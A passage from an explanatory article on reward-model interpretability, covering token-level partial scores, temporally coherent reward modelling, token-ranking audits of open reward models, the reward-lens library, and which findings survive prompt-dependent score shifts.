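The last two columns, unlike the first, show that "Rome, Georgia" starts well and goes wrong at the second token.

However, the increments add up to the final score whatever the partial scores are. If the partial score after "Rome" were 50, the increment for "Rome" would be 50 and the increment for stopping would be −48, for the same total of 2. So a correct total isn't evidence that the individual increments are meaningful. In ordinary reward models they mostly aren't, because training uses only the score at the end of the answer.

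Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two penalties to Bradley–Terry training so that the partial scores carry information. The method is called temporally coherent reward modelling. One penalty applies when a partial score is far from the final score, and the other when it is far from the score one token later. Both are smallest when each partial score equals the expected final score given the text so far. The partial scores are then a value function, and every increment after the first is an advantage under the policy that wrote the training answers.

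The second penalty is the sum of the squared increments, so minimising it freely would give the smallest shaped version of the reward, which is the divergence-free canonical form of Jenner and colleagues. Each partial score would then lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. Nikulkov avoids this by holding the later score in each increment fixed, so that training adjusts only the earlier one.

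To test the partial scores, Nikulkov checked how often each reward model picked the better of two answers, first from the whole answers and then from only the first half of each:

| Starting model | Conventional (whole, half) | DPO form (whole, half) | Temporally coherent (whole, half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9%, 48.0% | 78.2%, 73.6% | 84.2%, 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3%, 52.0% | 83.0%, 77.8% | 90.4%, 74.3% |
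| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6%, 51.1% | 84.4%, 79.8% | 92.5%, 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5%, 60.1% | 82.6%, 78.3% | 93.6%, 88.9% |

Conventional models do little better than guessing when they see only half an answer. The new training corrects much of this with almost no loss of accuracy on whole answers, while the DPO form is clearly less accurate on whole answers. In one example, an answer listed Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8. The conventional model's partial scores jumped around, while the new model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and then partly recovered.

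On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a version trained on mathematics scored 44.9 out of 100, while the best model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. The increments therefore help locate errors but miss many.

Partial scores also depend on how the reference model usually continues the text. "Rome" has a partial score of only 1 because the reference model makes half of those answers wrong by adding ", Georgia". If the model always stopped after "Rome", the partial score would be 2. Nikulkov found that even on the training data, partial scores only approximate the expected final score. High partial scores tended to underestimate the final score.

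### How researchers inspect these models

Much of the recent work studies the reward's scores or internal workings without rewriting the reward. An auditor can check whether a finding from this work would still hold if every response to a prompt had the same number added to its score, with a different number for each prompt. If it wouldn't, the comparisons used in training don't support the finding.

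Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, come closest to reading a whole reward function. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That is about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. One scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, and slurs and words for violence lowest. The other scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. The second-lowest token in its vocabulary was "homosexuals", at −11.31, which readers can recognize as a problem without training in reinforcement learning.

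A shift doesn't change this finding, since all the answers share a prompt. It also doesn't affect a comparison with rankings by volunteers on a website, who placed "Black people" at about 203 among more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, but the gap is large. The models also tended to score common words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, eight of the ten models did so even after Christian and colleagues used a regression to control for how positive or negative each word was. A shift wouldn't change this result either, because it changes the regression's intercept but not its slope.

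Some of their other figures change when the reward function is rewritten in an equivalent form. Average scores ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another, but these averages don't measure how strongly either model favors the answers. In a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, one model's best three-token answer scored 9.4 for the "greatest" prompt and 4.6 for the "worst" prompt. Adding 4.8 to the score of every answer to the second prompt would remove this gap without changing any preference, so the gap isn't evidence that the model penalizes negative answers even when the question calls for them.

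The *reward-lens* library instead shows how the score forms inside the network. The final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last internal state, and the library applies the same weights to earlier layers. Its developer ran it on about 695 pairs of answers for each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork, the score gap between the better and worse answers reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the type of comparison. These results compare two answers to the same prompt, so any shift common to both scores cancels.

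Explanations of a single answer's score are less reliable. If one layer adds 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt, it will be listed as the largest contribution to the score, though it affects no comparison between those answers. The library can also look for features, which are recurring patterns in the network's activity, and measure how closely each one aligns with the reward. A feature that responds only to the prompt's topic could align strongly with the reward and still never influence which answer scores higher.

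The library's main result is that a large contribution, in any list of contributions, can't be taken as a cause. Its developer compared each component's contribution with the effect of swapping its activity between the better and the worse answer. For one pair of answers in Skywork, a component in the last layer had the largest contribution, 5.60, but swapping the activity of a component in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.31. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs are very few, but they are enough to support this conclusion.

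| Finding | Does it survive a prompt-dependent shift? |
|---|---|
| Which single-token answer ranks highest or lowest | Yes |
| Common words score higher | Yes |
| A model's average score | No |
| The best answer to one prompt outscores the best answer to another | No |
| How deep in the network a preference forms | Yes |
| Which component contributes most to one answer's score | Not necessarily |
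| Increments for the second and later tokens | Yes, if the shift also applies to partial answers |
| Increment for the first token, with an empty answer fixed at 0 | No |

OpenAI's goblin investigation passes the same test, because it compared the scores of answers to the same problem with and without creature words.

### Could preprocessing help?

No one appears to have published an attempt to apply reward preprocessing to a language model's reward model. One obstacle is the number of possible answers. Jenner and Gleave could plot every reward in a gridworld, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion answers of just two tokens. An auditor would have to choose which answers to display and could easily miss a fault in the others.

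The more basic obstacle is that, for whole answers, the search can only choose one number per prompt. Minimising the L1 cost would subtract the median score of the sampled answers, turning 102, 100 and 100 back into 2, 0 and 0. This is a sensible way to display scores, and arguably easier to read than DPO's 0.73, −1.27 and −1.27, but it doesn't require a search or explain why the network scores "Rome" higher.

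Treating each token as a step doesn't help the search, even though it provides billions of potentials to choose from. With the prompt's potential fixed, splitting a score between tokens never lowers the L1 norm and often raises it, because the absolute values of the token rewards must add up to at least the absolute value of their total. In the example, the L1 norm of the increments is 4 over the three answers, compared with 2 when the whole score comes at the end. A sparsity search would undo the split and hide where "Rome, Georgia" goes wrong. Adding well-chosen shaping therefore makes this reward easier to read, unlike in the gridworlds, where removing shaping helped.

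Preprocessing might be more useful for rewards that score each step of a long task, such as a mathematical proof or a series of web searches. If such a reward includes a bonus for progress and a later penalty that cancels it, a search over potentials could remove both. The auditor would then see which step rewards could change the ranking of finished attempts.
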